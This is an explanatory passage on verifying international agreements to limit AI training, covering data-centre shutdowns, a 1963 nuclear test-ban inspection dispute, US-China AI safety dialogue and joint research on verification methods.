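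The simplest limit to check would be a complete shutdown. If every large cluster has to be off, inspectors don't need to know what the chips are doing, because any large use of power is a violation. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down for this reason, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 forum post by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert. Better verification tools would let them reopen for permitted work. That would make an agreement much less disruptive, since a shutdown would also stop the AI services that people and businesses use every day.

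Governments may also disagree about how much checking is enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation of what inspectors needed. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required inspections. An AI agreement could similarly end up covering only what satellites and sales records can show.

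Political interest grew during 2026. In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that experts see verification as essential because a company that slows down alone risks falling behind less cautious rivals. In 2024, Belfield thought an agency of US allies without China was more likely than one that included it. Such an agency could control much of the chip supply, but it couldn't reassure its members about what China was doing.

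The United States and China have at least begun to discuss AI safety. Their presidents' summit in Beijing in May produced a new dialogue, although Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced it as a formal result while the United States at first issued no matching statement. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, urged the presidents to make a joint statement on AI after the talks planned for September. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested more modest exchanges, such as sharing ways to test models for dangerous abilities.

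American and Chinese researchers have gone further than their governments. In November, their joint paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of checking shared safety commitments and called for research that both sides could trust. A joint trial at one data centre, with each side trying to cheat the other's inspectors, would test the methods before either country had to rely on them.
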